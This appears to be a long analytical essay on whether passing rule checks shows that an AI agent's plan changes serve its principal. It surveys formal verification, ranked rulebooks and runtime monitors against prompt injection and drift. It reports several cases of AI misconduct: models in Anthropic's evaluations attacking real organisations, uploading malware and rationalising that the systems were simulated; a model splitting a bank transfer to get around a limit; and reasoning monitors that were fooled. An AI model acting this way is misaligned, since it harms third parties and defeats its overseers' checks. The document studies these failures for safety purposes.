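Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reported three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and added a fourth in a longer assessment in September 2026. Across the four incidents, models gained access to real organizations' systems in seven test runs. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program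 to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The isolation of the test was an assumption about the environment. If the test had been isolated, attacking any machine within reach would have been harmless. A check with the rule "attack only machines that belong to the exercise" and the model "every machine within reach belongs to the exercise" would have passed all of these attacks.

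In July, Anthropic said the models had acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. The September assessment largely withdrew this explanation. The traces contained plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and the models tended to interpret it in whatever way allowed them to continue. When researchers showed individual tool results from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers edited the run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

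An agent in the middle of a task is a poor judge of whether the assumptions behind its permissions still hold. A second model that reads the agent's reasoning may not be much better. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the recorded runs, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitors that block actions during a run caught such behavior reliably. A program could have run a simpler test that doesn't depend on any model's judgment, by trying to reach a public website from inside the test environment before each run.

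Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. To catch this mistake, a check would have needed a record of who had authorized what, as well as a correct map of the network.

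### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend guarantees of this kind to very capable AI systems. Their proposal, known as *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

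One argument is that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, because testers may miss a failure that users find later. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The argument includes a comparison between AI and bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

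Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that a proof applies to a mathematical description and not to the world. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely. According to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

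Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models the proposal needs. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating how it affects the human body, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. And a user who receives a proof about a machine still has to check whether it describes the machine in front of them.

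In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters of the proposal would still have to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort examining the dangers directly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, answers these objections. It accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need to predict the exact temperature or have complete data about the starting conditions. During operation, a monitor can compare the model with new measurements and switch to a cautious backup if they don't match. Designers can also limit a guarantee to a short period and verify the system again before the next one.

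Such a cautious model makes the robot less useful. If the model allows for battery use of anywhere from 4% to 9% per segment, it covers the waxed floor, but the shield then has to plan for 9%, and the robot needs 37% charge instead of 22% before it may take the shorter branch. Widening the range makes the model more likely to be true, but it doesn't help with other kinds of change, such as a fire door that has closed behind the robot.

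Short guarantees help for a similar reason to the comparison with measurements: new observations can correct the model between checks. If the model stays the same, verifying ten steps at a time doesn't reduce the total risk, because the errors still add up over the run.

Dickson accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier, so the main disagreement is about models. According to the reply, AI should help build those too, but Dickson sees little sign of this for models of physics and biology. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

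The answer also depends on what the guarantee is about. Besides more ambitious goals, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that can't produce certain known pathogens. A designer can define these goals without simulating a human body. The hospital's rule that the door stays locked without a valid clearance is similar, because the hospital controls both the lock and the clearance records. A guarantee that the robot will reach the charger from corridor B needs a model of floors, beds and people, and the hospital has to keep checking that model while the robot is in use.

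## Why a passed check does not show that the change serves the principal

The hospital robot is stuck behind the beds in corridor A with a blood sample that the nurse wants in the laboratory by 10:00. It could propose any of the three detours below. The hospital's map labels two rooms as laboratories, one for blood tests and one for research, and the formula for the box rule accepts either.

| Detour along corridor B | Operating area | Lowest charge | Sample box | Result |
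|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the blood laboratory | Robot stays out | 31% | Opens in a laboratory | The sample arrives at 9:55 |
| To the charger | Robot stays out | 24% | Stays shut | The sample spoils |
| To the research laboratory | Robot stays out | 28% | Opens in a laboratory | Nobody there expects the sample |

All three detours pass the hospital's hard rules. A plan change *serves* the principal if it turns out better, by the principal's own aims, than keeping to the approved plan. Suppose the beds will be gone by 10:30 and the sample stays usable until noon. A robot that waited would deliver the sample late but in time for the test. Of the three detours, only the trip to the blood laboratory would be better than waiting.

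Four arguments generalize from cases like this to the claim that a passed check does not show that a change serves the principal. They rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### One verdict for all rule-abiding plans

The simplest argument generalizes from the three detours:

1. A checker's verdict on a plan depends only on whether the plan breaks a rule.
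2. Some plans that break no rule serve the principal, and others don't.
3. The checker therefore passes plans of both kinds, and a pass doesn't show which kind a plan is.

A designer who tried to avoid premise 1 by having the checker return a score, such as how far a plan stays from breaking any rule, wouldn't help the hospital. A robot parked at its charger with the box shut, far from the operating area, would get the best score.

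An agent that does nothing usually passes too. Rules that forbid actions permit inaction wherever standing still is safe, and most duties apply only after a trigger. For example, a robot that must sign a log when it hands over a sample can comply by never handing one over. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), a driverless car that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics literally might stay in the driveway, because entering traffic carries some risk of injuring a human. Real systems show a milder version of this problem. With the plan verifier by He and colleagues, every run on the long Toolathlon tasks obeyed the rules, but no model completed more than 19% of the tasks.

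### Two principals with the same rules

Suppose two nurses each send a robot with the same kind of sample, the same instructions and the same hard rules. Both robots encounter the beds and propose corridor B, where a rough stretch of floor has a small chance of ruining the sample. One nurse would accept that risk to have the result before an operation, while the other would rather have a late result than draw blood from a frightened child again.

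1. The checker works out its verdict from the proposed change, the rules and the environment model.
2. These three inputs are the same for both nurses.
3. The checker therefore gives both nurses the same verdict, although the change serves only one of them.

Unlike the argument from rule-abiding plans, this one rules out better sensors, a perfect map or a flawless checker as ways to separate good detours from bad ones. The corridors, robots and samples are the same in both cases, and only the nurses' wishes differ. The checker can't take those wishes into account unless somebody adds them to its inputs.

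### Results beyond the agent's own steps

The hospital wants the sample handed over so that the laboratory can analyze it and a doctor can treat the patient accordingly. The robot's permitted steps end at or just past the laboratory door, and whatever those steps are, the analyzer may still break down or the doctor may never read the result. So no finite sequence of permitted steps guarantees what the hospital wants, and checking such a sequence can't show that the hospital will get it.

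A runtime check also can never reach a final verdict on some goals. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of guaranteed service, which requires that every request eventually gets a response. No finite trace violates this liveness property for good, and none satisfies it for good, because a new request can always arrive.

This argument is the narrowest of the four. A plan verifier can prove that every path through a plan ends with a handover, as long as the tools behave as described. Zhu and Wang's success theorem likewise covers the case where the agent closes its task. When the agent's own steps complete the goal, as in paying an invoice, the argument applies only until the payment goes through.

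### Comparing two futures when only one occurs

Suppose the robot takes corridor B and reaches the laboratory at 9:55. Whether this served the hospital depends on when the beds in corridor A would have cleared, since the robot could then have reached the laboratory that way in ten minutes.

| | Beds gone at 9:40 | Beds gone at 10:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes corridor B | Arrives at 9:55 | Arrives at 9:55 |
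| Robot waits | Would have arrived at 9:50 | Would have arrived at 10:40 |
| Effect of the detour | 5 minutes lost | 45 minutes saved |

The robot left before the beds moved, so its trace is the same in both columns. The argument runs as follows:

1. A change serves the principal only if it turns out better than keeping to the plan would have.
2. A trace records what happened and leaves out what would have happened otherwise.
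3. The same trace can therefore belong to a change that served the principal and to one that didn't.

Clarkson and Schneider provide the theory for requirements of this kind. They call a requirement that judges each execution separately a *trace property*. It is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system with the set T of possible traces satisfies it if every one of them is acceptable:

T ⊆ P

The robot's three hard rules are trace properties. A *hyperproperty* judges the system's whole set of traces at once. It is a set H of acceptable trace sets, and the system satisfies it if

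T ∈ H

One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all executions. Suppose a system has ten executions with one request each. Nine take half a second and one takes three seconds, so the mean is 0.75 seconds and the system satisfies the policy. Whether the slow execution is acceptable depends on the other nine, so nobody could judge it alone. Another example is *noninterference*, a secrecy policy under which deleting all the commands of users with a high clearance must not change what users with a low clearance observe. To judge one execution, an analyst has to compare it with a second execution that leaves out those commands.

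"Better than obeying" has the same structure as noninterference. Let v(t) be the value of a trace t to the principal. For every trace t in which the agent changes its plan, and every trace t′ in which it keeps to the plan under the same circumstances, the requirement is

v(t) > v(t′)

A monitor can't test this by watching a run, because t and t′ never both occur. A designer can compare them in a simulation, but needs a model of when the beds would have moved and a measure of value. The hospital's three rules include neither. Clarkson and Schneider give a method for verifying requirements whose violation can be shown by comparing a fixed number of executions. The method analyzes a description of the system before it runs, and they had no complete method for hyperproperties in general.

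They also identify a problem with checks that only let an agent narrow its options. If a system satisfies a trace property, so does any version of it with fewer possible traces, but this isn't always true of hyperproperties. In their example, a program randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original couldn't do, but it reveals the secret.

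The hospital robot could do the same. Suppose it may carry any sample along either corridor, and the hospital doesn't want the robot's route to reveal which patients have an infection. If the robot changes its plans so that all infectious samples go along corridor B and all others along corridor A, each trip still uses a permitted corridor. Zhu and Wang's central test, that a change must never add to what the agent may do, would accept every change. But a visitor who watches the corridors could tell which patients are infectious.

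### Writing the goal into the rules

One could object that the hospital wrote too few rules. If it adds "deliver the sample to the blood laboratory by 10:00", the trips to the charger and the research laboratory fail the check. A checker that examines whole plans can enforce this rule to the extent that its environment model is accurate.

This reply succeeds completely for some tasks. Shahriyar and colleagues' contract for paying an invoice fixes the amount, currency and payee. It also lists the accepted plans, which can include every route to the payment or only the primary one. Before scoring the agent, their program constructs an authorized payment itself to check that the task is still possible.

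If the principal wants exactly this payment and nothing else, a passed check on the finished run does show that the agent served the principal. An agent that does nothing fails the check. Two principals who share the contract want the same outcome, and the finished trace shows whether the payment was made. We also don't need to estimate what the old plan would have achieved, because no outcome is better than a correct payment.

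The reply requires a goal that is complete (it contains everything the principal cares about in this task) and checkable (a program can decide from the trace whether the agent has reached it). Completeness is harder to achieve. Suppose the invoice is a duplicate of one the company paid last week. The agent pays the right amount to the right payee and the check passes, but the company has lost money. Someone can add the condition that the invoice must be unpaid, but the next invoice may be for goods that never arrived.

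Each of these additions improves the contract, but the checker still can't detect whether another condition is missing, because it checks everything against the text. A passed check therefore shows that the change serves the principal only if the text captures what the principal wants. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their system does not guarantee that the principal chose a desirable contract. Similarly, the checks by Shahriyar and colleagues cover every outcome in a small model of the task but do not establish what an arbitrary request means.

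Writing down the purpose of a rule can be just as hard. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer. The model refused and cited the limit when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had a transfer tool. Each transfer is within the numerical limit, so a check on single amounts would pass both.

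The bank's policy also forbade splitting a payment to get around the limit, so the researchers could count the two transfers as a violation. But a program enforcing this ban has to determine which transfers belong together, and two $1,000 payments for separate, real invoices from the same supplier look exactly like a $2,000 payment split in two.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply their findings to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A *complete contingent contract* would perfectly align the agent's incentives with the principal's aims by specifying what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that writing such a contract is routinely impossible. The table lists some of the reasons they give, with invented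 examples from the hospital.

| Why contracts have gaps | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of every situation. | A burst pipe moves the blood laboratory to another floor. |
| Drafting costs time and effort. | The staff don't write separate rules for each of 200 kinds of sample. |
| Nobody can verify some conditions. | The robot must not frighten patients, but its sensors can't measure fear. |
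| The parties plan to renegotiate later. | The hospital leaves night deliveries open until it has a night schedule. |
| A third party will fill the gap. | The duty manager decides which of two urgent samples goes first. |

A contract can also look complete but miss what the parties meant. For example, suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The text doesn't excuse the farmer if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas are rotten.

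People manage with such contracts because the law and local customs supply *implied terms* that fill the gaps in the written ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, knowing that a court might award damages, that the employer might fire them, and that breaking other people's things is wrong.

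The hospital could add a rule against knocking over vases, but that rule can be wrong too. The boxes may contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, which would matter far more than the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing down a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need ways for an AI system to consult norms outside its own reward function.

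Their argument is about reward functions, but it also applies to safety specifications, since people write those in advance too. A short contract for one payment may have no gap that matters, but plan changes often follow an event that nobody planned for, which a contract is less likely to cover.

Adding only the checkable part of a goal can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that when only part of a job can be measured, rewarding that part can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A robot that learns to maximize punctuality might likewise drive faster over rough floors. A fixed deadline has less of this effect than a reward, because the robot gains nothing by arriving before it.

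### Refusing a change that would help

A fixed rule can also block a change that would serve the principal. The table shows all four combinations for the robot.

| | Serves the hospital | Does not serve the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | Takes corridor B and delivers by 9:55 | Parks at the charger until the sample spoils |
| Fails the check | Delivers an urgent sample with the battery down to 9% | Enters the operating area without clearance and leaves the sample there |

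The hospital would probably forgive the missing percentage point if a patient's life depended on the sample, but the battery rule has no exception.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane. It can avoid a crash only by crossing a double solid line. A checker that treats both "do not collide" and "do not cross the line" as hard rules would reject every available path. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* points out that a rule against letting anyone come to harm, taken literally, would forbid braking suddenly to avoid a crash, because the passengers could suffer whiplash.

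Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, respond by ranking the rules. Each rule assigns every outcome a number for how badly the outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds the car spends above the limit. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

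"Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", so the car crosses the line to avoid a collision. No outcome is ruled out entirely, so if every option is bad, the car picks the least bad one.

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested a planner with six ranked rules. In one scenario, a lane change was the only way to avoid a stationary car, so the planner had to relax a rule about lane lines. In another, a lane change would have caused a collision with a different car, so the planner relaxed a low-ranked speed rule and stopped.

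Ranked rules would also help a robot that is already breaking a rule, such as the one left with 18% charge when the hospital raised the minimum to 20%. If the rule counts the minutes spent below 20%, the robot breaks it less by driving to the charger than by standing in the corridor until the battery is empty.

But somebody has to choose the order, and the choice can be contentious. In another example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane and an oncoming car occupies the other, so the vehicle will hit one of them. They give higher priority to avoiding collisions that are the vehicle's own fault than to avoiding those that others cause, so the vehicle stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This ranking limits liability. Ranking collisions by the force on human bodies, another rule they describe as possible, might lead to a different path. They would like national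 regulations, based on public discussion, to set the priorities. Developers would then settle whatever the regulations leave open.

A strict ranking also can't weigh a small breach of one rule against a large breach of another. If the battery rule ranks above the delivery, one minute at 9% counts as worse than the loss of any sample, however urgent. If the delivery ranks higher, the robot may run its battery flat for a routine test. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined with weights, which permits compromises, but the hospital then has to choose the weights. Ranked rules reduce harmful refusals in the conflicts that the rule writers foresaw, but a pass still doesn't prove that a change serves the principal, because the ranking itself may not capture what the principal wants.

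### Failing the task instead

Microsoft has chosen to accept some harmful refusals. Under the draft code of conduct it published for its own models in September 2026, a model should fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking a rule in the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The code takes precedence over the policies of the organization that operates the model, which take precedence over the user's wishes. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the draft counts any violation as a failure, in response to concerns that AI systems may take dangerous steps to finish a task.

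Several of the rules described in Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) would apply directly to plan changes. They require models to stay within their authorized scope and not to start goals of their own, gain further access, get around restrictions in their environment or continue after their authorization expires. Operators and users can't override these requirements.

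Alongside its hard rules, the draft asks models to weigh the risk of enabling harm against that of refusing a legitimate request, taking into account how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be. Microsoft has not yet trained its models on the code. It opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

Under this policy, the robot with the urgent sample would stop and report that it can't deliver without breaking the battery rule. This has an advantage over letting the robot judge its own exceptions, because the robot may be wrong about the urgency or somebody may have deceived it. A person who receives the report can still allow the trip or carry the sample.

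The policy works less well when nobody responds in time, and it doesn't work at all where failing the task isn't safe. The car in front of the obstacle can give up on its destination, but it will still crash unless it crosses the line. Microsoft's approach suits software agents better than fast-moving machines, because software agents can usually stop without causing damage.

### How much evidence a pass gives

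A pass can still be evidence, though not proof, that a change serves the principal. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often helpful changes pass than unhelpful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the robot's proposed changes would serve the hospital, and that 95% of those pass the check, as do 80% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals.

| | Would serve | Would not serve | Share that would serve |
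|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 570 | 320 | 64% |
| Fail | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |

A pass raises the probability that the change serves the principal from 60% to only 64%. A failure lowers it much more, to 27%, but the check also refuses 30 changes that would have helped.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the check by the ratio of the two pass rates:

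(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.95 / 0.80) ≈ 1.78

Odds of 1.78 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64%. If the agent plans so that every proposal passes, both pass rates are 100% and their ratio is 1. The probability then stays at 60%, and the pass provides no evidence about the principal's interests.

Many systems in this field aim to ensure that every change the agent carries out passes the check. They return each refusal to the agent until it proposes something that passes, or they let it choose only from permitted actions. This is good for safety, and it can also make the agent more useful if the feedback guides it towards a better plan. That improvement raises the probability, before the check, that a change serves the principal. But when every change passes, a pass is no further evidence that a particular change serves the principal.

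A hospital can recover some of the lost evidence by also recording refused proposals. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the scenarios that first required some arithmetic. The bank blocked these attempts, so a principal who saw only the completed transfers would not have known about them. A change that passes after seven refusals deserves more scrutiny than one that passes at once.

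This calculation can be done roughly for real agents with results from He and colleagues. For 50 airline tasks, He and colleagues report how often agents without a guard completed the task, how often they broke no rule, and how often they did both. The right-hand column is calculated from these figures.

| Model | Tasks completed, all runs | Tasks completed, runs that broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
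| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 53% (17 of 32) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 48% (14 of 29) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 52% (15 of 29) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 63% (26 of 41) |

The four models together completed the customer's task in 55.5% of all runs and 55.0% of the runs that broke no rule. Runs that obeyed the airline's policy were therefore no more likely to complete the task than runs overall. This may be because an agent that gives up early has fewer opportunities to break a rule.

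These figures cover whole runs, not individual plan changes. With 50 tasks per model, the differences for single models are too small to mean much. Task completion is also a rough measure of whether the agent served the principal.

For a pass to raise the hospital's confidence that a change is helpful from 60% to 90%, helpful changes must be six times as likely to pass as unhelpful ones. If 95% of helpful changes pass, at most about 16% of unhelpful ones can pass. More safety rules of the same kind are unlikely to bring the rate that low, because a robot that parks at its charger would pass those too.

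## Checks that try to judge the principal's goal

A check on hard rules gives the same result for two nurses who want different things because it has no information about what either wants. Some newer checks use that information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to supply it. A language model can infer the user's intent, or the user can express it through policies, approvals and limits on what the agent may access.

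### Asking a second model

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, had a language model compare an agent's steps with the user's requests. They wanted to stop prompt injection, the attack that CaMeL also defends against. Task Shield works in four steps:

1. The model extracts every instruction from the user's messages and keeps them as a list of tasks.
2. It also extracts the instructions contained in the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' output.
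3. It scores from 0 to 1 how much each of these contributes to each of the user's tasks, and adds up the scores.
4. If a tool call's total is 0, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent what the user asked for.

The researchers tested the check on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge. The check cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50% to 70%.

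Requiring a score above 0 doesn't stop most of an agent's own bad plan changes, because most of them contribute something to the user's request. It does stop an order to send money to a stranger, which contributes nothing. The robot's detour to the research laboratory would probably pass, since the nurse did ask for the sample to go to a laboratory.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines aligned actions more strictly. Under this definition, an action is aligned if the agent takes it to carry out the user's instruction, it has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and it can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. The action doesn't have to be efficient or even succeed, so a check that applied the definition perfectly could still pass a detour that takes longer than waiting.

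DeAction is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A quick check passes actions that are obviously a normal step in the task. For the rest, a language model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke does, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If the model rejects the action, it explains why, and the agent can propose another.

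The researchers collected 2,264 actions from recorded runs. Human annotators had labeled 1,000 of these actions misaligned. In the table, precision is the share of flagged actions that were misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned actions that the check flagged.

| Judging model | Task Shield: precision | Task Shield: recall | DeAction: precision | DeAction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
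| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.6% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | 75.8% | 88.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3% | 73.6% | 89.9% | 76.8% |

Task Shield's flags carried little information here, since flagging every action would have given a precision of 44%. However, Task Shield was designed for tool calls, and the researchers had to adapt it.

The last row implies that DeAction passes 93% of aligned actions and 23% of misaligned ones. With the invented numbers from the previous section, passing the safety rules raised the probability that a detour serves the hospital from 60% to 64%. Passing a check with DeAction's rates would raise it from 60% to 86%, if detours were as easy to judge as these actions. DeAction's flags are less reliable when misaligned actions are rare. If 5% of actions were misaligned, about 63% of its flags would be false alarms.

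In live tests with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction cut the success rate of attacks from 60% to 6%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7%. Two other agents did slightly better on ordinary tasks with DeAction than without it. But planted instructions were the easiest kind of misalignment to detect. The agent's own errors, which include most bad plan changes, were harder. DeAction also sometimes defined relevance to a task too narrowly, so a check like this could reject a sensible detour.

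Checks that judge one action at a time can also miss a failure of the whole run. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates whether each action serves the task from whether the whole run does. A cooking assistant can find the requested recipes and also switch on the microphone, so the run serves the task while one action doesn't. With plan changes, the reverse can happen. Every turn along a detour may be a reasonable step towards the laboratory, even though the whole detour misses the deadline.

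Other successors use the model to answer a narrower question. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a language model only for calls that its earlier layers can't decide. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the model judges whether the account number comes from the file's ordinary content or from a passage containing instructions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a check on whether traceable evidence in the agent's context supports each call. If not, the check can block the call and ask the user. These questions are easier to answer than whether a payment serves the user, but the account number can be genuine even if the user already paid the bill last week.

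### Ordinary tasks with hidden hazards

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails on harmless requests that become dangerous because of the state of the computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The researchers added other entries to the browser history, so the agent can either delete only the YouTube entries or take a shortcut that deletes others too.

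They built 45 such tasks from ordinary ones that the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They left each instruction unchanged and made sure a safe solution existed. A program then checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had damaged anything.

| | No guardrail | With the strongest guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
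| Stopped after repeated blocks | | 4.4% |

The guardrail, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, made one unsafe run safe and stopped another. It also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. The 37.8% figure shows that a guardrail can miss most of the hazards that the agent misses, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause damage in everyday use, because the researchers planted a hazard in every task.

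The same guardrail had done well on single actions. It labeled each action in a separate set of 324 as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and was right 79.9% of the time. It made no mistakes on actions from ordinary runs, but was right only half the time on actions from the runs with planted hazards.

DeAction, which reached 84% accuracy on its own benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 58% on this set. Most of the drop seems to come from the third label. DeAction often labeled unsafe actions as unrelated, which counts as an error even though a guardrail would block the action either way. The published precision and recall figures imply that it gave one of the two blocking labels to nearly four fifths of the actions that should have received one, about the same share as on its own benchmark.

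### Measuring drift

Another approach is to measure how far the agent has moved from its goal. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents retrying a task after a failed attempt. It first works out where the earlier run went wrong and gives the agent advice for the next one. During the new run, it converts the goal and each action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how dissimilar they are.

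The program intervenes at a dissimilarity of 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else. To tolerate a single exploratory step, it smooths the scores with a moving average in which the newest score has a weight of 0.3. If the average stands at 0.2 and the next action scores 0.8, the new average is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

This is high enough to trigger an intervention for a destructive action but not for an ordinary one. In high-risk cases, a language model has to confirm the drift before the program intervenes.

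On 123 customer-service tasks that an agent had failed, up to three plain retries solved 53. With advice before each retry, the agent solved 74, and with interventions during the run as well, it solved 85. Adding the interventions let it solve 16 tasks it had failed with advice alone, but it also failed five it had previously solved. The gain was largest in banking, where most interventions in the newly solved tasks were reminders about required steps, so these results provide little evidence about the drift score itself. The program also acts only after a tool has returned its result, so it can correct the next step but can't prevent a step that has already drifted.

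A dissimilarity score can also misjudge purpose. A program may rate "cancel the reservation" and "keep the reservation" as similar because they concern the same subject, while a good workaround can look very different from the original request.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which uses fixed rules instead. The rules are based on the four phases of SWE-agent's standard plan for repairing software faults, from finding the fault to validating the patch. LivePlan blocks an action that skips certain phases or continues a loop. If the agent merely spends more than seven steps in one phase, LivePlan lets it continue but adds advice. A second language model writes advice only after a rule has detected a problem, because a model that must both judge and advise may find problems that don't exist.

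| Agent's model | Faults fixed, SWE-agent alone | Faults fixed, with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% |

These figures are for SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. A variant that consulted the advising model every five steps also fixed more faults than the agent alone, but it caused 44 runs to fail that had succeeded without help, compared with 11 for LivePlan.

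LivePlan's rules measure departure from a standard way of working, which is useful when that way of working is good. They contain nothing about what this user wants. An agent could go through all four phases in order and still repair a fault the user didn't ask about.

### Learning a user's standing wishes

Users often leave wishes out of their requests. A nurse may prefer a late result to drawing a child's blood again, but mention it only after the robot has carried the sample down the rough corridor. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to learn such wishes from corrections. This is harder than storing what the user says. Of 331 messages in which programmers corrected or clarified an agent's work, 135 pointed out a problem without stating what the programmer wanted instead.

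LiveAsset compares the agent's first result, the correction and the revised result to infer a requirement. It stores the requirement with an explanation of when and why it matters and any related facts. In the paper's example, a user objects to an unsupported claim in a hair styler review about how much time the styler saves. LiveAsset infers that personal claims must reflect the user's experience, and notes that the user hasn't timed the styler. When a later draft contains the sentence "I save 10 min.", a language model matches the sentence to the requirement and has the agent replace the number with a placeholder.

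In one test, the agent repeated earlier research and reporting tasks using GPT-6 Luna. With LiveAsset, it met 92.5% of the requirements it could have learned, compared with 80.1% when it received the full record of earlier conversations instead and 21.8% when it received neither. LiveAsset's advantage was less consistent on new tasks. On one benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 95.7% with the full record and 86.6% with LiveAsset. The corrections came from simulated users who could consult the benchmark's scoring criteria, and real users are probably less consistent.

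A pass from LiveAsset isn't conclusive either. In 10 of 78 runs, its final check found nothing wrong although the agent had left a requirement unmet. The check also runs too late to stop an action such as a payment, because the agent's tools have already taken effect, though there is still time to correct a draft before the user receives the reply.

### Asking the principal

The obvious alternative is to ask the principal, who knows things that no model can infer but may still fail to notice what is wrong with a proposal. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

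In the first study, participants had an agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

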